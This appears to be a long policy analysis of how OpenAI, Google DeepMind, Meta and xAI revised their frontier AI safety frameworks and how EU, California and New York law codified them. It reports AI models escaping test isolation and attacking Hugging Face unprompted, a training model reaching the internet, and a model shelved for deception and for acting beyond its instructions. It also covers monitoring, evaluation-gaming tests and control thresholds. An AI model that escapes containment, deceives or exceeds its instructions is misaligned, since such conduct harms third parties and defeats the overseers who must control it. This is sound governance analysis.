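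This second problem seems more serious than the first, because a chief executive rarely needs to overrule advisers whose standard permits almost any reasonable decision. Outside testing is not a firm check either, since OpenAI promises independent evaluation only if it thinks a deployment warrants it, and only "when available and feasible".

### No version 3 yet

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it had not done so by 7 August 2026, when it warned that a model might be Critical. On 18 August, the company said that it would "evolve" the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the plan the same day. OpenAI released the model in September under the old text.

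OpenAI has apparently not published a new version of the Preparedness Framework since then, but it has published other documents about its safety practices. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, proposes that developers be required to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, describes the company's safeguards from training to release. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws. That document left the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

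Version 2 is therefore the text against which to judge OpenAI's conduct in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face's systems during a test |
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | OpenAI declares Astra Critical |
| Early September | OpenAI begins to release the model as GPT-6 Astra |
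| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models after another escape |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 5 November | OpenAI introduces GPT-6 Cyber |
| November | OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical in cybersecurity |

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced so that the test would show their full abilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised some systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, although nobody had instructed them to attack it.

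Few of the framework's rules clearly applied to testing. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity, so the framework required safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", but a test is arguably not a deployment. The framework's section on evaluations calls for versions of a model that almost never refuse a request on safety grounds, but gives no rules for containing them.

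OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. The company admitted that it had focused on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

The incident also closely matched the danger of "long-range autonomy", which OpenAI had demoted to a research category. The term means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. In April 2025 OpenAI thought it did not yet understand this threat well enough to set formal thresholds. Fifteen months later its own models attacked another company unprompted. Thresholds might not have prevented the attack, but they would have given OpenAI a reason to prepare for it earlier.

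The framework requires OpenAI to check the evidence and review its safeguards if they appear not to be working. OpenAI went further and stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools, until it had secured each kind of work. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

OpenAI then put stronger barriers between its models and the internet and expanded its monitoring. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something suspicious. For the highest-priority alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

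OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time of the incident and concluded that they would have prevented it. Even if that is true, companies have to switch some safeguards off to find out what a model can do, so the isolation has to work without them.

### Astra reaches Critical

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a new model it was preparing for release, was Critical in cybersecurity. Astra played no part in the Hugging Face incident. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

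OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reports how well the model could exploit software flaws. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen these flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials run by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer, and combined several operating system flaws to gain full control.

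OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this finding, since its promise to halt at Critical gave it a reason not to. The first route to the threshold requires attacks on "many" critical systems, and OpenAI could have avoided the Critical label by arguing that a browser and an operating system were not enough.

At the Critical level, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also required safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI planned a release.

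OpenAI paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and monitored every use of the model as an agent. It had already stopped some of Astra's training during the two-week pause, and it held back larger runs for future versions for longer. It continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before declaring Astra Critical.

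Whether this counts as a halt depends on when the duty began. If it began on 7 August, OpenAI did not fully comply, because it continued some development while still working out the safeguards. If it began only with the formal finding on 1 September, OpenAI can argue that it had specified the safeguards by then. The second reading fits the rule's wording, which covers models that have crossed the threshold. But it has an absurd result, because a company could avoid a halt by taking longer to decide. Anthropic addressed this in its 2025 policy by treating a model as over the threshold when the company could not rule that out.

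OpenAI also never published a standard for the Critical level in the framework itself. The September post describes two dangers, malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, and lists safeguards against each. The post is loosely a specification, but OpenAI wrote it for a model it was about to release.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

The framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards met this condition, and Fortune (2026) reported on 8 September that the release had begun a few days earlier.

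OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

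The figures show a large improvement, but they don't show that the risk was low enough. Astra still did not refuse 8.5 percent of the jailbreak requests. Other safeguards, such as classifiers and account monitoring, may catch most of these. But without a stated level of assurance, nobody outside the company can tell whether 8.5 percent was well within the limit or 20 percent would also have passed.

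OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date", but problems with its other models continued. On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted the large run, a model in training reached the public internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not do this. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

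This again went beyond the framework's duty to review failed safeguards, unless the models concerned were themselves Critical. The pause evidently did not cover product launches, since OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in the week after the escape, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

### The model OpenAI did not release

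GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October. Gangwar reports that it was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. On 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal broke the story, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception. It also went beyond its instructions without checking back for further directions.

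No rule in the framework forbids releasing a model just because it is deceptive. Deception falls under another research category, "undermining safeguards". If a model with High or Critical capability tends to deceive, OpenAI must show that its safeguards are sufficient despite that tendency. The framework suggests arguing, for example, that the model has shown very few signs of misalignment. OpenAI could hardly have argued this for GPT-6.1 Astra, but it might still have argued that monitoring would catch any harmful action.

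OpenAI therefore probably had a choice, and it chose the cautious option at some commercial cost. The decision is good evidence about its conduct in September 2026, but weaker evidence that the framework's text restrained it, because the framework does not state the standard the model failed to meet in a form that an outsider could apply.

### The later releases

The cancellation slowed OpenAI only briefly. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, on 5 November. Later that month, the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes. It also rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in AI self-improvement, which means it helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

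The framework required little more for these models than for the first Astra. They needed safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk, both during development and before release. For High self-improvement, OpenAI needs only adequate security controls, though it wrote in 2025 that by this point it would need to have made significant progress on preparing for Critical. In 2025 the company had treated Critical as a level that would need new rules, but by November 2026 it had rated several models Critical under the old rules.

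OpenAI's practice became stricter in the meantime. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarises the November account of its safeguards. Models and their safeguards must pass one safety review before they move from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI trains its models without live internet access and has teams of models try to break out. It can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

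Version 2 describes none of these practices in this much detail, so OpenAI is doing more than its framework specifies. That is better than doing less, but the company could drop these practices without revising the framework.

### How much the framework constrained OpenAI

The evidence that OpenAI's framework affected its decisions is fairly strong for August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. A follow-up, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), said this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing work on a model because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April for the same reason, but its policy did not require this.

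The framework had also affected earlier models. In June 2025, as OpenAI's models approached the High threshold in biology, the company described how it would strengthen its safeguards and expand testing. In February 2026 it began to treat a model as High in cybersecurity, and it says it has strengthened those safeguards with each launch since. Because OpenAI had set the thresholds in advance, it did not have to start deciding what counted as dangerous when a valuable product was almost ready.

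The delays were short, however. OpenAI released Astra about four weeks after the first warning. It also attributed the August slowdown to both Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face incident, in which its models had broken into another company. The incident alone would probably have forced some kind of pause.

In November OpenAI said that its stricter demands for evidence were slowing releases. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra makes this plausible, but those demands came mostly from decisions OpenAI made after July, and version 2 of the framework had not changed. The framework probably affected when OpenAI released its models and with which safeguards, but there is no clear case of it forcing the company to give up a model it wanted to release.

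OpenAI made all these judgements itself, but some outsiders can now check them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Version 2 of the framework does not require the pilot, so OpenAI can end it without breaching the framework. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which AI agents had escaped from testing environments, and asked a court to order safeguards.

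## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: later frameworks and their revisions

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published their frameworks later than Anthropic and OpenAI, with Meta and xAI publishing only as the Seoul deadline arrived in February 2025. All three have since rewritten them. Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks now cover more dangers, but each company has removed a plain statement about stopping. xAI's first version was an unfinished draft, and its later versions are more complete but in some ways less definite.

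| Company | Versions |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.0 (17 May 2024), 2.0 (4 February 2025), 3.0 (22 September 2025), 3.1 (17 April 2026) |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework (3 February 2025), Advanced AI Scaling Framework (7 April 2026) |
| xAI | Draft (10 February 2025), Risk Management Framework (20 August 2025), Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (31 December 2025, revised 30 June 2026) |

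### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". Each is the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way if nobody took precautions. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* began with seven, covering autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattack and AI research.

Since a model might cross a level between two rounds of tests, Google planned "early warning evaluations" that a model should pass well before it became dangerous. It aimed to run them after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, a looser schedule than Anthropic's or OpenAI's at the time.

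The first version of Google's framework described five levels of security and four levels of deployment safeguards, but Google had not yet decided which of them each dangerous ability required and left that to future work. A model could therefore have reached a critical level of ability before Google had decided how well to guard it.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, was still the newest on the company's *Frontier Safety* page in July 2026. It differs from the first version in these ways:

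| Subject | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 3.1 (2026) | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting | "would put on hold" deployment or development, or add protocols | No sentence about a hold | Weaker |
| Self-replication | Threshold for models that can "run and sustain additional copies" of themselves | No separate threshold | Weaker |
| AI research threshold | Algorithmic progress faster "by 3X" | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Weaker |
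| Rivals' models | Not mentioned | Can justify lighter safeguards | Weaker |
| Security | Not matched to thresholds | "Security level 2+" or higher recommended for each | Stronger |
| Manipulation | Not covered | "Harmful manipulation level 1" | Stronger |
| Misalignment | Left to future versions | "periodic residual risk assessments" | Stronger |
| Internal use | Some monitoring at higher safeguard levels | Approval needed for some "high-risk internal deployments" | Stronger |

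### How the hold disappeared

In version 1.0, Google wrote that if a model reached the warning stage before safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols. Either way, it had to ensure that no model reached a critical level without suitable security, and that no such model was deployed without suitable safeguards.

Nine months later, Google DeepMind (2025) made the hold optional, writing in version 2.0 that a response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published in September, omitted the sentence, and Google has not restored it.

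Google kept a firm condition on releases. Under version 2.0, an internal body had to approve a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is low enough) before Google could make a model that had reached a critical level generally available. Version 3.0 extended this requirement to all external deployments. Version 3.1 allows an exception for small, private releases that Google considers low-risk.

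*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still counted version 3.0 as having conditions for halting both deployment and development. This is fair for deployment, since a company that needs approval to release a model must hold it back without it, but seems generous for development. Google may keep training a model beyond a critical level if it has secured the weights to the recommended standard or "otherwise" judges its security adequate. It does not state what it would do if security fell short, so readers have to infer that it would stop.

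It is also hard to tell from Google DeepMind's framework who would order a stop. Version 2.0 named three councils that might review a response plan, including an AGI Safety Council. The later versions refer only to "the appropriate governance function". The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at Google could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. It also reported that Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause in frontier development only if other leading companies paused too.

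### When rivals' weak safeguards become a reason

Google's framework has in effect included a competitor clause since version 2.0, though no section is labelled as one. In that version, Google recommended a security level for each threshold and added that the recommendations would "only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them". For models that could fully automate AI research, it recommended protection against theft by states, but said this "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

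The point about theft is reasonable, because expensive security at Google protects the public much less if a thief can take an equally capable model from another company. But the same is true for every developer, and one of them has to invest in security first.

Google also broadened the exception. Under version 2.0, it could lower a recommended security level if its model was no more capable than widely available models "that have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Version 3.0 required only that the other models had "weaker security applied". That is a much worse reason to relax security, because it depends on how badly other companies guard their models rather than on whether those models have turned out to be fairly harmless.

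In version 3.0, Google applied similar reasoning to releases. When Google judges whether its safeguards against misuse are adequate, it can consider whether a rival has released an equally capable model with few safeguards, because the additional risk from Google's own model "is likely low" in that case. Unlike OpenAI, Google does not have to announce that it has relied on a rival's weak safeguards, or stay safer than the rival. Rivals' models are not among the factors Google lists for judging deployment safeguards at the AI research thresholds, where the main danger may come from Google's own use of the model.

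### Manipulation, misalignment and internal use

Version 3.0 of Google's framework added a threshold for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Google called this threshold exploratory. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework five months earlier.

Google's treatment of misalignment has been less consistent. Version 2.0 set two levels for a model that might deliberately undermine human control. At the first, the model understood its situation well enough and was stealthy enough to evade basic oversight. At the second, it could do so even while Google monitored its written reasoning. Version 3.0 described the whole misalignment section as "illustrative only" and included no rules for deciding when the risk was acceptable.

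Version 3.1 gave the first level practical consequences again by making it one of Google's new tracked capability levels, which cover significant but not severe harm. Once a model reaches it, Google "will carry out periodic residual risk assessments" and will add safeguards if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable. This is a clear improvement on using the level only as an illustration. However, the new version dropped the second level, which covered models that could defeat monitoring. Google had no solution for such models and had listed the problem as future work. No threshold now marks the point at which monitoring stops being enough, although a model that reached that point might also reach one of the AI research thresholds.

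Google also went beyond the Seoul text by covering its own use of its models. Under version 3.0, a model that reached an AI research threshold needed an approved safety case before any "large scale internal deployment". In version 3.1, Google changed "large scale" to "high-risk", giving automating AI research and building internal security infrastructure as examples. The new wording should cover small but dangerous projects that the old wording left out, though Google decides which uses are high-risk.

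Google's new Security Level 2+ sets a higher standard against misuse by adding defences against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Anthropic, by contrast, had narrowed its own protection against insiders in May 2025. Google only recommends the level and can decide that something lower is adequate, so Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* overstates this by calling it a commitment.

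Google DeepMind has removed the numbers from its thresholds. For AI research, version 1.0 specified a tripling and version 2.0 specified "e.g. 2x", but the figure was then dropped. For cyberattack, version 2.0 described a model that cut the cost of a serious attack by a factor of ten or more, while version 3.0 refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". When it announced version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had "sharpened" its definitions. The new definitions may match Google's concerns more closely, but an outsider would find it much harder to tell whether a model had met them.

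### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safety tests. This led to a dispute about disclosure. Google published a short card about three weeks after the release and a fuller one at the end of April.

Google said that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments.

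Google had a defence based on the wording of its commitments. It had promised at the White House to publish a report on each significant new release, and in Seoul to report publicly in general terms, but neither commitment set a deadline. No version of Google's own framework includes a promise to publish a report on each model. But the "experimental" label is a poor excuse, because people outside Google were already using the model, and a safety report is much less useful to them if it arrives weeks later.

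Version 3.1 partly addresses the problem by requiring Google to assess a new frontier model before its first external deployment. The exception for low-risk releases covers only small, private ones, so Google could not avoid the tests by calling a public release experimental. Google also publishes separate safety reports on its website, including one for Gemini 3 Pro, but the framework still sets no deadline for publishing the results.

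### Meta removes the word "stop"

Meta rates each frontier model as moderate, high or critical by how much it could contribute to a catastrophe. In its first framework, the company wrote that if a model reached the critical threshold and the risk could not be mitigated, "we will stop development and implement the measures" listed in a table. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* repeats the sentence almost word for word but omits "stop development and".

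| Subject | February 2025 | April 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical models | "Stop" | "Develop with Mitigations" | Weaker |
| High-risk models | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" | Weaker |
| Contribution to a catastrophe | "uniquely enable" | "substantially contribute to" | Stronger |
| Dangers with thresholds | Cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus "Loss of Control" | Stronger |
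| Public reports | No fixed criteria | A "preparedness report" for each frontier release | Stronger |
| Named decision-makers | None named | "Chief AI Officer" and "Director of Alignment and Risk" | Stronger |

Meta deserves some credit for disclosing both of the weaker entries in its change log, since Anthropic left its broader competitor clause out of its own log in 2024.

The new rule is stricter than its label suggests. Elsewhere in the framework, Meta writes that it will continue developing a critical model only if it has "defined, implemented and validated" safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower. But in the table of thresholds, Meta requires only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels". It does not define "acceptable" there, so a manager under pressure to continue would prefer that version.

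Meta says it will protect the weights of a high-risk model against theft and tampering, but it will do so for a critical model, the more dangerous level, only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". This is odd, because any allowance for commercial practicality surely belongs at the less dangerous level, if anywhere.

The change from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute to" works in the other direction. It may matter more in practice, because a softer rule that applies to real models can restrain a company more than a strict rule that no model triggers. Meta defines a uniquely enabling model as an "essential controlling factor" in an outcome, while a model contributes substantially if it is a "material factor". A model that saves terrorists months of laboratory work they could have done without it is a material factor but not an essential one, so it could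 now be rated high, when it might not have been under the older standard.

Meta also closed a gap in the Seoul text, under which a developer could avoid the commitments by staying slightly behind the leaders. Meta's framework now counts a model as frontier if Meta trained it with at least 10^26 operations, or if it is likely to be more dangerous than Meta's existing models in one of the covered areas.

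### Meta's rules on loss of control

To keep AI systems under human control, Meta concentrates on preserving its ability to assess a model before deployment and monitor it afterwards. It does not try to list every way a system might escape control. Assessment could fail if AI research sped up so much that new capabilities appeared faster than Meta's staff could test for them, or if models behaved well only in tests. Monitoring could fail if a model disabled its monitors or learned to avoid them.

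The assessment has two stages. In the first, Meta checks for fairly basic abilities:

- completing software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more
- performing differently when under evaluation
- carrying out a second task with a conflicting aim without doing much worse at the main one

A model that shows any of these goes on to harder tests, such as whether it can do the research of a senior Meta engineer or reliably evade monitoring. For evasion, it is enough that Meta "cannot rule out" the ability. A similar rule led Anthropic to activate its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025. If the model could contribute substantially to a loss of control, Meta analyzes it further to decide whether to rate it high or critical.

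Two hours is a low threshold for a frontier model in 2026, so most of Meta's new models should reach the second stage. Meta then has a general duty to reduce the risk to moderate, but its specific plans are mainly to expand detection, prepare safety cases and research ways to keep models monitorable. It does not say which safeguards would be enough.

Meta's framework does set some numerical thresholds. A model with the basic abilities should score at least 40 percent on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, and at most 50 percent on a test of misaligned behaviour. For biological weapons, a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time on one set of questions, and at least 40 percent of the time under typical attacks on its safeguards. Few current frameworks give figures like these that outsiders could check. But the thresholds are lenient, and Meta presents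 them as examples that it may change.

The cyberattack rule is better because it has a measurable trigger and a definite consequence, though Meta runs the tests and chooses the challenges. Meta gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If the model reaches a 75 percent success rate in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and delays that deployment until harder tests are complete.

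Meta's Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk assign the rating, and either of them can decide on deployment. Knowing who they are helps with accountability, but neither is independent of the company. Meta promises to protect employees who report breaches of the framework. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement.

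### What closed models change

Meta built its reputation in AI partly by publishing its models' weights, but it has since moved away from this for its most advanced models. This shift makes the change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" easier to defend, because Meta can filter requests, monitor accounts and withdraw a model if it keeps the weights. Once weights are public, anyone can train the safeguards out of the model, and Meta cannot recall it.

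Meta has not ruled out open releases, but its framework treats them more strictly. Before releasing a model openly, Meta must consider attackers who can retrain it, and must itself train the model in dangerous subjects to estimate how capable it could become. Meta must still bring the risk down to moderate after accounting for such retraining. That would be very difficult for a high-risk model, so in practice the rule may still work as a ban on publishing its weights.

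Meta's White House promise to protect unreleased weights also matters more now that it covers weights the company wants to keep private.

The public also loses some outside scrutiny, because researchers can't examine a closed model as freely as an open one and must rely much more on what Meta tells them. The new preparedness reports should therefore explain the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for a release, including known problems such as a model that hides its reasoning. Meta published its first report, on the model Muse Spark, alongside the new framework. It called the framework "significantly updated and more rigorous", which is accurate for the coverage and reporting but not for the rule for critical models.

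### xAI's draft and the missed deadline

xAI (2025) brought out a draft in time for the Paris summit. It applied only to "future models not currently in development", so it placed no limits on the Grok models people were already using, or on the next one if training had begun.

The draft did have a promising structure. xAI listed public tests of dangerous knowledge and, for each, left the maximum score as "X%" with an example figure. The example for a test of practical virology was 15 percent, although the best models of January 2025 already scored 35.4 percent. For a test of hacking skill, it was 30 percent, compared with 35 percent for the leading model. If xAI had adopted these numbers, it would have needed safeguards that kept Grok's scores well below what the model could otherwise achieve.

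xAI considered its safeguards "adequate only if" Grok's scores were within the thresholds. But it allowed that the expected benefits of some releases might outweigh the risks on a particular test, as with a hacking model that helped defenders more than attackers. That example is reasonable, but xAI attached no conditions to the exception.

xAI planned to replace the draft within three months. It missed the date, 10 May 2025, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported from the Midas Project's findings. The replacement came on 20 August, twice as long after the draft as xAI had planned.

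xAI's August framework was a disappointing replacement for its February draft. xAI (2025) described the thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize". AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* identified the loss of the draft's test thresholds as the biggest difference. METR still counted the August framework among those with capability thresholds, so xAI had apparently not removed every measurable limit, but it had not filled in the details it left blank in February.

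AI Lab Watch also questioned whether xAI's security was as good as the company claimed. A week after the framework appeared, xAI's chief executive, Elon Musk, alleged that an engineer had taken the company's entire code repository. This was only Musk's account, and it concerned code rather than model weights. If it is true, xAI was poorly protected against theft by its own staff, and a criminal group could recruit or blackmail one of them.

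### Do xAI's thresholds require anything?

xAI became part of SpaceX in 2026, and regulation increasingly shapes its framework. In xAI (2025), the version of 31 December, it stated that it was complying with California's new law. SpaceX told investors that xAI faced regulatory risk in the EU, California and New York, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). The version that took effect on 30 June borrows terms from the EU's Code of Practice.

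| Subject | Draft, February 2025 | June 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | "future models not currently in development" | xAI's frontier models, "such as Grok" | Stronger |
| Dangers | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control | The same, plus "Harmful Manipulation Risks" | Stronger |
| Thieves to guard against | "a motivated non-state actor" | "state-sponsored actors" as well | Stronger |
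| Thresholds | Tests with example scores | "risk tiers" without published scores | Weaker |
| Imminent catastrophe | "would temporarily fully shut down" the system | "may temporarily fully shut down" the system | Weaker |

The main rule in xAI (2026) is fairly strong as written. xAI "will only proceed" with the development, release or use of a model if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Unlike the draft's rule, this one does not depend on a handful of public tests.

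But xAI refers to thresholds and risk tiers without publishing where they lie or at what level a risk stops being acceptable. Its final decision reflects "an overall judgment" of the evidence. It lists measures it may take to keep risks acceptable, such as limiting some features to trusted customers or repeating the assessment, but a high score on a test of virology or hacking does not by itself oblige it to take any of them.

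The Future of Life Institute, using evidence from before this revision, had found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision. The June text adds a limited procedure, requiring somebody at xAI to find the risks acceptable before the company proceeds. The criticism still largely holds, because outsiders can't tell when xAI ought to judge the risks unacceptable. The institute also found that xAI had published no test data on its models' ability to do AI research, and no evidence of a substantial safety team. The lack of evidence of such a team is especially worrying because the new rule depends entirely on the judgement of the people who apply it.

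xAI also weakened its shutdown commitment, a smaller change but one that is hard to excuse. Both versions cover cases where xAI has already concluded that running a system would "materially and unjustifiably" increase a risk. In the draft, the risk was of a catastrophic event, and xAI wrote that it would shut the system down until it had a more targeted response. In the new version, xAI wrote only that it may do so. The new wording also covers lesser risks, which could explain some flexibility, but xAI could have kept the firm commitment for catastrophes.

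### Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia

It is harder to establish whether Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have revised their frameworks. In December 2025 *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed all three without version numbers or any sign of a major rewrite, but it also listed no number for xAI's framework, which had replaced a draft by then. Any of the three companies may also have revised its framework without announcing it, since Zhu found many unannounced replacements across the industry. At that time, Microsoft graded dangerous abilities from low to critical, and Amazon promised "appropriate safeguards" once a model crossed a critical threshold. Nvidia had a condition for halting development but no capability thresholds, so it is unclear what would trigger the halt.

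## When publishing a framework became a legal duty

The EU, California and New York have all written parts of the voluntary practice into law. Legislators in both states wrote in their laws' findings that the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice, but that not all of them disclosed enough (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Large developers must now by law do much of what companies promised in Seoul, though they still decide most of what their frameworks contain.

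| Question | EU code, safety chapter | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Signatories with the most advanced models on the EU market | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | The same, if the model has a link to New York |
| What must they publish? | Summaries, "as necessary" | A framework, and a report with each new model | The same, but the framework must go into detail |
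| What if they change the framework? | Changelog with reasons; new text to the EU's AI Office within five business days | New text and reasons published within 30 days | The same |
| How soon must they report a serious incident? | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Must they stop if the risk is too high? | Yes, by their own criteria | No such rule | No such rule |
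| What is the maximum fine? | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties apply since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### The EU code

The EU's AI Act legally requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice gave OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of such models. The code, published on 10 July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signing is voluntary, but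 companies that do not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires much more of a framework than the Seoul text did. A signatory must divide each main risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's current level. It must also estimate when its models will reach a higher tier, and leave a safety margin in case its tests understate a model's abilities. At least once a year, it must check whether it has followed its framework and record any lapses.

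Under the chapter, signatories also "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, with no exception for when rivals are careless. So Anthropic, which dropped its general pause commitment in February 2026, still has a fairly similar one under the code, at least for models it offers in Europe. In July 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the chapter might shape norms worldwide. There is some evidence that it has, because xAI's framework promised in June 2026 to proceed only when risks are acceptable, in wording close to the code's.

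Each company still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, as under the Seoul commitments, but it must now justify them to the AI Office, which receives the unredacted framework. The public may see much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks only "as necessary", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Mistral can therefore probably follow the code without ever publishing the framework it promised in Seoul.

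*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, though it is still subject to the Act. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", Euronews (2025) reported.

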